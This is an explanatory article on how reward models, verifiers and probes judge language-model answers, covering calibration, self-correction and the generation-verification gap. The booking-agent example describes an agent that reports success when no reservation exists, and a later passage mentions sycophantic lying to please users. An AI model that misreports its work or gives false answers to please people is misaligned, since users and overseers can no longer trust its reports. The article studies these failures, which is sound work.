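# Whether AI systems can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, and how reward models and verifiers train that ability

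## What does it mean to tell right answers from wrong ones?

Language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write software and do tasks like booking a flight, and they get some of it wrong. Companies have to sort the good answers from the bad when they test a model before release. They also do this on a huge scale during training, because much of what a modern model learns comes from scores on its own answers. A model in use has to do it too, to decide whether to stop, try again or report that it has no answer. Researchers call whatever does the scoring a grader, whether it is a person, a program or another model. How well a grader can work depends first on what "right" means for the question.

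### Three kinds of right

A machine can check some answers without relying on anyone's opinion. A calculator can check whether 17 × 24 is 408. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability, gives a model a reported fault in a real Python project and then runs the project's test suite on the repair. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) lists what a fixed procedure can certify about a piece of work, for example that it compiles, passes tests, matches a reference answer or satisfies an arithmetic identity. Somebody chose each of these properties in advance to stand for rightness, so a test suite can certify that a repair passes the tests but not that the repair is good.

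Other answers need an expert to read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, by the count in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the written arguments.

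People still have some reading to do even when a Lean proof exists. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, and its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof alongside a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the two do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but a computer check of that code does not verify the written proof.

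Having experts check answers takes a lot of time. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a set of university-level proofs for testing AI graders, 48 people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking solutions. Where possible, two of them read each problem's solutions, and a third settled disagreements. Medical advice also needs informed readers. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) lists healthcare among the fields where a check has to cover safety and open-ended nuance as well as a final answer.

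Ethical answers are hard to grade for a different reason: people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what is right. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to move her father, who has dementia and wants to stay in his own house, into a care home. A program can check that the fees fit her budget, and a geriatrician can estimate how likely he is to fall on the stairs. She would still have to decide how much his wish should count against his safety, and how much she is obliged to give up to care for him. Her brother might accept every figure and still disagree with her. A third reader could resolve a disagreement over a proof because mathematicians largely share an idea of what a valid proof is, but a third opinion about the care home would only show which view had a majority. Philosophers dispute whether ethical questions have objectively correct answers, so a developer who wants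 to grade answers to them has to choose a standard first.

The boundaries are not sharp. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) uses "semi-verifiable" for fields like poetry and philosophy, which have standards for good and bad work that are hard to turn into a procedure. An expert can fault an ethical argument for a contradiction or a false premise without having special authority over its conclusion.

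### Producing, judging and acting

Writing an answer, judging an answer and acting on the judgement are separate abilities, and people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. In an example from Anthropic, an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task) ends its work with the message "Your flight has been booked". The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database.

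In the booking example, producing is the series of steps the agent takes to try to make the booking, and judging is looking at the database and concluding that the booking went through or failed. The agent then has to act on that judgment, either by trying again or by telling the customer the truth. An agent that sees no reservation but reports success anyway has judged correctly and behaved badly, and it would still get full marks on a quiz that only tested whether it could tell if the booking had succeeded.

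*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports a strong correlation between how well a language model solves reasoning problems and how well it grades solutions when prompted to. This is only a correlation, and different systems can do the two jobs. One model can write solutions, a second can score them, and a few lines of ordinary code can discard the low-scoring ones.

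### How a model learns from scores

Developers first train the model to predict text. They feed it an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token, a word or piece of a word, that actually comes next. This stage rewards the model for predicting the text whether or not the text is true, so the model also learns to predict the many errors on the web.

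Learning to predict text also isn't enough to make a model answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model trained only to predict text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

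That further training usually begins with more prediction, this time on examples of questions with good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning. In the general definition of Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent has a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is a policy that earns the largest expected sum of rewards. For a language model the policy is the model itself, the action is its answer and, in the simplest arrangement, the reward is one score that a grader gives the finished answer. In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make

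$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

as large as possible. That is: draw a question $x$ from the training set $D$, let the policy $\pi_\theta$ write an answer $y$, take the score $r(x, y)$, and average over many such draws.

In the 17 × 24 example, the model might sample four answers, 408, 398, 408 and 418, which the grader scores 1, 0, 1 and 0. The average is 0.5. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens in the two above-average answers more probable and the tokens in the other two less probable. It does the same for thousands of other questions, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this stage. Apart from that penalty, only the scores determine which answers become more probable. If the grader had given 398 a 1 by mistake, the same arithmetic would have made 398 more probable.

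The two main versions of the method are named for the source of the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, which developers first train on people's choices between answers. RLHF exists because so many requests can't be checked automatically. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and there is no answer key for which poem is better, as there could be for who is president. People can still say which poem they like, but this records only a preference, and people sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

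Reinforcement learning can be a small part of the computation used to train a model. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Lambert puts it at 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for the earlier training on text prediction, though he adds that reinforcement learning's share has grown since. This raises the question of how much a model learns from the scores and how much the training only brings out what it had already learned from text. Lambert thinks the second explanation fits light reinforcement learning well, but fits the heavier training of the leading models less well.

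### Two uses for a grader

A grader can also help without being used to train the model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to one question and the user gets the one the grader scores highest. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first.

Telling right answers from wrong ones can greatly improve a model's results when it makes several attempts. Suppose a model gets a certain sort of problem right one time in five. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A perfect grader would pick a right answer whenever there was one, so the user would get a right answer about 89% of the time. Picking at random would leave the user at 20%, so the entire gain from the extra attempts depends on the grader.

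The other use of a grader is to supply the reward in training, as described in the last section, and a grader that chooses well may do less well there. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that process reward models, which score a solution step by step, beat outcome reward models, which score it as a whole, at ranking finished candidates, but show no advantage as a source of reward in reinforcement learning. They suspect that step-by-step training data are scarce, which leaves the scores noisy. A mistaken score in best-of-N also spoils only one choice, whereas in training it affects the weights, and the policy then writes more answers of the kind that earned it.

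### What each grader compares an answer with

Names for graders overlap in the literature (Liu and colleagues note that reward models often go by the name "verifier models"), so it helps to sort them by what each one holds an answer up against:

- Program: answer → tests, a reference answer or the rules of a formal language → pass or fail
- Verifier model: answer → what it has learned from solutions marked right or wrong → a probability that the answer is correct
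- Reward model: answer → what it has learned from people's choices between answers → a number, higher for answers of the kind people prefer
- Judge: answer → written instructions, often with a rubric (a list of criteria), a reference answer or a rival answer → a grade, often with reasons

A verifier can be a program that checks correctness or a learned model. Learned graders are trained on past labels, and what they learn may not apply to new material. Liu and colleagues report that most reward models do markedly worse when the subject, the difficulty or even the format of the reasoning changes.

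A judge is a language model that grades by following a prompt, and it has to interpret what it reads. One grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) contains a problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme from 0 to 7. It instructs the judge to treat the scheme as advisory and not to insist on the same technique. The judge therefore needs mathematical reasoning to decide whether an unfamiliar technique is valid, because the marking scheme can't settle that.

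### Counting the errors

All of these graders make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Here are invented counts for a grader that marks 200 answers:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 108 | 12 (false negatives) | 120 |
| Wrong answers | 20 (false positives) | 60 | 80 |
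| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 108 out of 128, or 84%. Recall is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, here 108 out of 120, or 90%. If the grader gives a score instead of a verdict, both figures depend on the pass mark, and a stricter mark usually raises precision and lowers recall.

Precision also depends on what share of the answers being graded are right. The same grader might be given 200 answers to much harder questions, with only 20 of them right. If it still accepts 90% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, it accepts 18 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 29%. Anyone who trains a model on problems it mostly fails faces this problem.

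False negatives can occur when a grader's designers anticipate too few of the right answers. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, found a loophole in the booking policy while solving a problem in τ2-bench, a simulated customer-service test. It failed the test as written. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user, though an airline might disagree. False negatives also occur when grading includes a formal checker. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. Of 56 fully correct proofs, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a recall of 73%.

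Filling in such a table requires a source of truth more reliable than the grader. *LeanSide* used experts who checked the proofs by hand. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests its answer grader, a language model that compares answers with a key, on answers deliberately made right, wrong or empty. Nobody can label the rows for the care home question until somebody has chosen the standard.

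Papers also differ over what counts as a positive. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering calculations, uses an automatic check that looks for errors, so a positive is a flagged error. In correct answers, 7 of the check's 15 flags marked a real error, a precision of 47%. A false positive here is a flag on sound work, whereas for a grader of answers it is a wrong answer marked correct.

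## Do language models know when their own answers are right?

The easiest way to grade an answer is to use the model that wrote it. Researchers have tested how well this works by asking models how sure they are, by reading their internal activations, and by giving them a second attempt at the question. "Knowing" here means only that something in a model's output or internals differs between its right and wrong answers. Such a difference usually exists, but the confidence that models report is often far too high, and on some tests a model that revises without outside help loses nearly as many right answers as it gains.

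### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that of the answers it rates at 70%, 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each band $b$ by its number of answers $n_b$ out of $N$:

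$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\,\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets 45 of them right, then gives 50% confidence to another 40 and gets 18 right. Its accuracy is 75% on the first group and 45% on the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

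A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help in choosing between answers. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, but it gives right and wrong answers the same score. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both calibration and this separation, and lower is better.

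### Asking the model

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and much-cited Anthropic study, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the larger models gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right. The match got much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. Comparing options is apparently easier for a model than deciding whether any of them is correct.

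To test a model on its own work, researchers had it write an answer, then showed it the question and that answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it gave to "(A)" is called P(True). Answers with a P(True) above one half were right far more often than answers in general. P(True) was well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples; without them, it mostly stayed near 50%. The models were also worse at telling right from wrong among their own answers than among those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are answers it already rated as plausible.

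Kadavath and colleagues then trained a model to predict, before it answered, whether it would get a question right. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the target. They tested the predictor on other kinds of question, and then trained a second version on every kind except school maths. The AUROC figures were:

| Tested on | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all but school maths |
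|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |

So the ability carries over in part, though calibration on the new tasks was often poor. A predictor like this might have learned which questions are hard for everybody rather than which ones it can answer itself. The researchers checked this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests at least a little self-knowledge.

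### What preference training does to confidence

Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model's high probabilities were all too high, scaling them down would reduce its prediction error, so training would make that adjustment. Training on human preferences doesn't push a model towards calibration in this way, because the reward depends on whether people like the answer. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

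Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly calibrated after RLHF, but changing the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities, largely fixed this. The same temperature worked on three different tests, so the training had probably made the probabilities too extreme without changing their order. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do harm that changing the temperature wouldn't fix.

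*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps locate the cause by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The original and a version trained further on example answers were both better calibrated than a third version, which had also been trained directly on people's choices between answers, a method called direct preference optimisation.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Qwen3 30B's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test rose from 81.4% to 83.2%, while its ECE rose from 4 points to 14. Across the six models, ECE rose by about 16 points. They also showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as something the user had written. Average confidence was higher when the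 answer was presented as the model's own, by 16 points when measured by P(True) and by 27 points when the model chose from a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high". The models were better calibrated when the answer was presented as the user's. This gain may be smaller than it sounds, because lowering every confidence score would reduce an overconfident model's ECE without making it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

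It's less clear whether to read a model's probabilities or ask it for a percentage. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that stated percentages were better calibrated than the underlying probabilities in several closed models that had been through RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found them much worse calibrated, perhaps partly because their test asked for a confidence in each of four options in turn. Three of the four were wrong, so a model that reports 90% for every option does very badly.

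### Current models

Stated confidence now varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who was there could answer, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time earns a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had the internet and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

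Newer models also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents and examined the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence on average for these answers and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

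The gap between confidence and accuracy is much larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They dropped 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model's estimates averaged 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

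Still, the estimates were somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. Four of the 17 conjectures that the model rated at 75% or more were solved, compared with five of the other 70. This result rests on only nine successes, though, five of which came from two groups of linked problems. The study's design also somewhat inflates the overconfidence, because the model picked problems on which its estimates were high, and estimates that err upwards are more likely to be picked, but this could hardly account for a gap of 51 points.

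### Reading the model's internals

A model's stated confidence might be a poor guide to what its internals contain. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden activations. Researchers look for signs of correctness there with a linear probe. They collect the activations $h$ for answers that they have already marked right or wrong, and fit a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

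$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

predicts the mark, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself stays unchanged. They then try the probe on answers that it has not seen.

This needs marked answers, which are exactly what people lack on the hardest questions. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to manage without them, called contrast-consistent search. They turn each question into a pair of statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". Exactly one of the two is true, so the probe's probabilities for them, $p^+$ and $p^-$, should add up to 1, and one of them should be near zero. Training makes this quantity small:

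$$\big[\,p^+ - (1 - p^-)\,\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\, p^-)^2$$

But other things besides truth can also flip between the two statements. If every question in the set quotes somebody's opinion about the answer, a probe that detects agreement with that opinion gives 1 to one statement in each pair and 0 to the other. This brings the quantity to zero even if the person is always wrong. The method does remove the most obvious difference in each pair, the wording of "Yes" against "No", but Farquhar and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) restates this objection as a hidden assumption of the method. The objection seems to rule out treating consistency as proof that a probe has found truth. It doesn't apply in the same way to probes trained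 on marked answers, although those can go wrong too.

Probes have done well on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. According to *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe on the hidden states can predict with good calibration whether an intermediate answer is correct, and stopping the model once the probe is confident significantly reduces computation. Without this intervention, the models often kept rechecking answers that were already correct, so they made poor use of the information in their hidden states.

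A probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* by disabling parts of a small model they had trained on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) stopped the model from verifying its answers. They found similar components in a general-purpose DeepSeek-R1 model. But checking that puzzle only requires comparing a result with a target given in the question, so the finding may not extend to problems where the model has to work out what a right answer would look like.

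Some probes predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained one on activations from trivia questions, and it also worked on several other datasets, but not on school maths. What looks like an ability to recognise correct answers may therefore partly be an ability to recognise easy questions. That would help a system decide when to ask for help, but it couldn't pick the best of ten answers to the same question, because all ten would get the same score.

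### Do probes work on new kinds of question?

If a probe has found something like truth, it should still work when the subject or the phrasing changes. Some probes fail when a statement is negated. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements scored almost perfectly on such statements from the fourth layer on. On negated versions of the same statements, probes from the fourth to tenth layers had an AUROC near zero, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both. The early-layer probes were presumably detecting whether two things go together, such as a city and its country, regardless of what the sentence claimed about them.

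However, wording alone doesn't explain the successes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained predictors on only the words of several truth datasets, and the predictors did little better than chance on most of them.

Probes have more trouble when the new dataset is quite different from the one they were trained on. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on three datasets together and testing on a fourth raised the results by 23 to 42 points in the three models for which the paper gives figures. Transfer also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over a trivial baseline when tested on new datasets, while probes on Gemma and Qwen models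 fell below the baseline on average.

Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. Orgad and colleagues, whose work *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) summarises, found that probes carry over between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail between very different ones. They concluded that models contain several distinct notions of truthfulness. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one probe trained on all of its datasets did well on all of them, so a shared signal exists alongside the specialised ones. This is weaker evidence for a shared signal than success on a kind of question left out of training would be. Developers would particularly want to catch sycophantic lying, where a model gives a false answer to please the user, but the paper found that its probes and those from earlier work missed it.

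Probes generalize better within a single field. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that medical truth probes held up across writing styles and specialties, but less reliably across collections of text. The probes' raw probabilities were severely miscalibrated, so a hospital would have to correct them before use.

### Giving a model a second try

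*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models improve their answers by reviewing them, as they ought to if they can tell right answers from wrong ones. The models answered a question, criticised their answer and then answered again, with no outside feedback. Accuracy fell for nearly every model and test. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense.

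Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the use of the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With the key, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7% on the common-sense test. The key prevented the models from changing right answers to wrong ones, which they couldn't avoid on their own.

Newer models do better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on tasks that included finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Substituting the values into the formula shows whether a proposed solution is right. A second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%.

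The same procedure gave very different results on expert-level multiple-choice questions. Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11% to 13.5%, but it abandoned more than three quarters of the answers it had first got right and made up for them with correct answers to questions it had first got wrong. That looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science problems, self-correction by five models without a built-in reasoning stage made 342 answers worse and 233 better.

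*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li that found stronger models correct a smaller share of their mistakes, apparently because their remaining errors are deeper.

Reasoning models recheck their own work without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems, and marked each point where the working reached a candidate answer. Over 90% of the rechecks that followed left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. Rechecking made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

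These figures probably understate how much reasoning models correct themselves. They cover only what happens after the first candidate answer, so they exclude mistakes that the model fixes while working towards that answer. When the first answer was right, there was nothing left to fix. Kang and colleagues did find that training on examples with more reflection raised accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all of it through better first answers.

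### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model that could tell when it was likely to be wrong might still answer confidently, because its training rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for saying "I don't know". RLVR creates the same incentive when its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

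Their remedy is to charge for errors and state the price in the question. Suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p \times 1 - (1 - p) \times 3 = 4p - 3$$

points from answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is more than 75%. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. (The paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

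The rule works only as well as the model's estimate of $p$. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. A model that reports 98% confidence but is right 82% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in its top confidence band, would answer and lose an average of 0.8 points per question. Scoring also can't fully explain overconfidence, because companies report results on many of the same benchmarks and their models still differ widely in calibration.

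Developers can also directly train a model's estimate of whether its answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the usual right-or-wrong reward with proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which a model does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right. If the true chance is $p$ and the model reports $q$, its expected Brier penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained stated confidence in a similar way and found fewer confident errors with no loss of accuracy. Its analysis of the model's internals suggests that text prediction had already produced a signal of whether an answer was right, and that the extra training mainly improved how the model put that signal into words.

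## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

Even with good training, a model's confidence reports can be no better than its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Many researchers expect judging to be easier than answering, because checking a solution often takes less work than finding it. If that is true of language models, a model could improve by separating its right attempts from its wrong ones, and a weaker grader could supervise a stronger model. It is true for some kinds of problems, but checking adds almost nothing on trivia questions, and the same grader catches fewer mistakes when a stronger model makes them.

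### The intuition from computing

Sudoku is the usual example. To check a filled-in grid, a program confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the printed digits are unchanged. This check takes a fixed number of steps and is always correct. Solving the puzzle can mean trying a digit, following the consequences and starting again. As grids get larger, checking time grows slowly, but nobody knows a method that solves every large grid in a reasonable time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, give factoring as another example. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

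A learned verifier has no such procedure. It reads a problem and an answer and produces a verdict, with no guarantee that it has looked at every step. Zhou and colleagues found that models asked to check a solution tend to work out their own answer and compare the two. Checking this way can't be much easier than solving the problem, and a model that gets the problem wrong may reject a right answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this sort. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that the verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest.

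Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that some tasks are easy to solve but hard to verify. A programmer might take a minute to write a program that works on ordinary inputs, then a day to make sure that no unusual input breaks it. Alibaba's Qwen team argues that verification is now the harder problem for code.

### The generation-verification gap

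How much does checking add in practice? Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this by comparing a model's accuracy before and after a verifier filters its answers. For a generator $G$ (the model that writes the answers) and a verifier $V$, their generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(G, V) = J(G_V) - J(G)$$

where $J(G)$ is the share of the generator's answers that are right and $J(G_V)$ is the share among those the verifier keeps. (The full definition also lets the verifier give answers more or less weight instead of keeping or dropping them.) Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 40 are right. If the verifier keeps 50 of them, including 30 right ones, accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 points. A verifier that discarded answers at random would have a gap of about zero.

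Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the same model grade each one. On two sets of maths problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap whenever they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The smallest models had no gap, or a negative one, with nearly every method of checking. The results for trivia and for small Sudoku puzzles (4 × 4 grids) were quite different, as these figures for the Qwen-2 models show:

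| Model size (parameters) | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

For trivia, the researchers reason that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and that rereading an answer doesn't supply a missing fact. Kadavath and colleagues found that models can predict which trivia questions they will get right. That finding is compatible with this explanation, because such a prediction doesn't help a model choose between answers to the same question.

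On Sudoku, the 72-billion-parameter model nearly tripled its accuracy by filtering its own answers, while the smaller models gained nothing. The check is mechanical, and a few lines of ordinary code could do it perfectly, but an easy check apparently doesn't help a model that can't carry it out reliably. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of maths marking in their training text and very little Sudoku checking.

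When the researchers repeatedly trained models on the answers they had kept, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, and the models were less likely than before to produce at least one right answer in many attempts at a question. The researchers think the models may have failed to recognise rare right answers and so settled on wrong ones.

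### Many attempts, one choice

When a model makes thousands of attempts at a problem, even rare right answers matter, because a verifier could pick them out. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer. Coverage is the score the model would get if a perfect verifier chose among its answers. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 128 competition-style maths problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000.

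Accuracy in choosing the right answer hardly improved over the same range, whether the method was to take the most common answer, the answer that a reward model scored highest, or the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. The biggest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, the model had produced a right answer to nearly every problem, but the user would have received a right answer less than half the time.

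A majority vote will miss an answer that turns up in one sample out of a hundred. A reward model could in principle find it, unless the rare right answers were lucky guesses reached through faulty reasoning. To test this, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to easier school maths problems and found that over 90% of it was sound. A verifier would usually have had good reasoning to recognise, even on the problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time. Of the 15 solutions they read to those problems, 11 were sound, one was not, and three belonged to a problem with a mistake in its answer key.

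When a program can test the answers, extra attempts help a model solve more problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults in a set of real software projects with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it produced at least one repair that passed the project's tests for 56% of the faults.

### The ceiling an imperfect verifier sets

As the earlier example of a grader marking 200 answers showed, precision falls when fewer of the answers are right. To put this in a formula, suppose a model gets a question right with probability $p$ on each attempt, and a verifier accepts right answers at a rate $t$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

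$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, this is 90% for a question the model gets right half the time, but only 32% for one it gets right one time in twenty.

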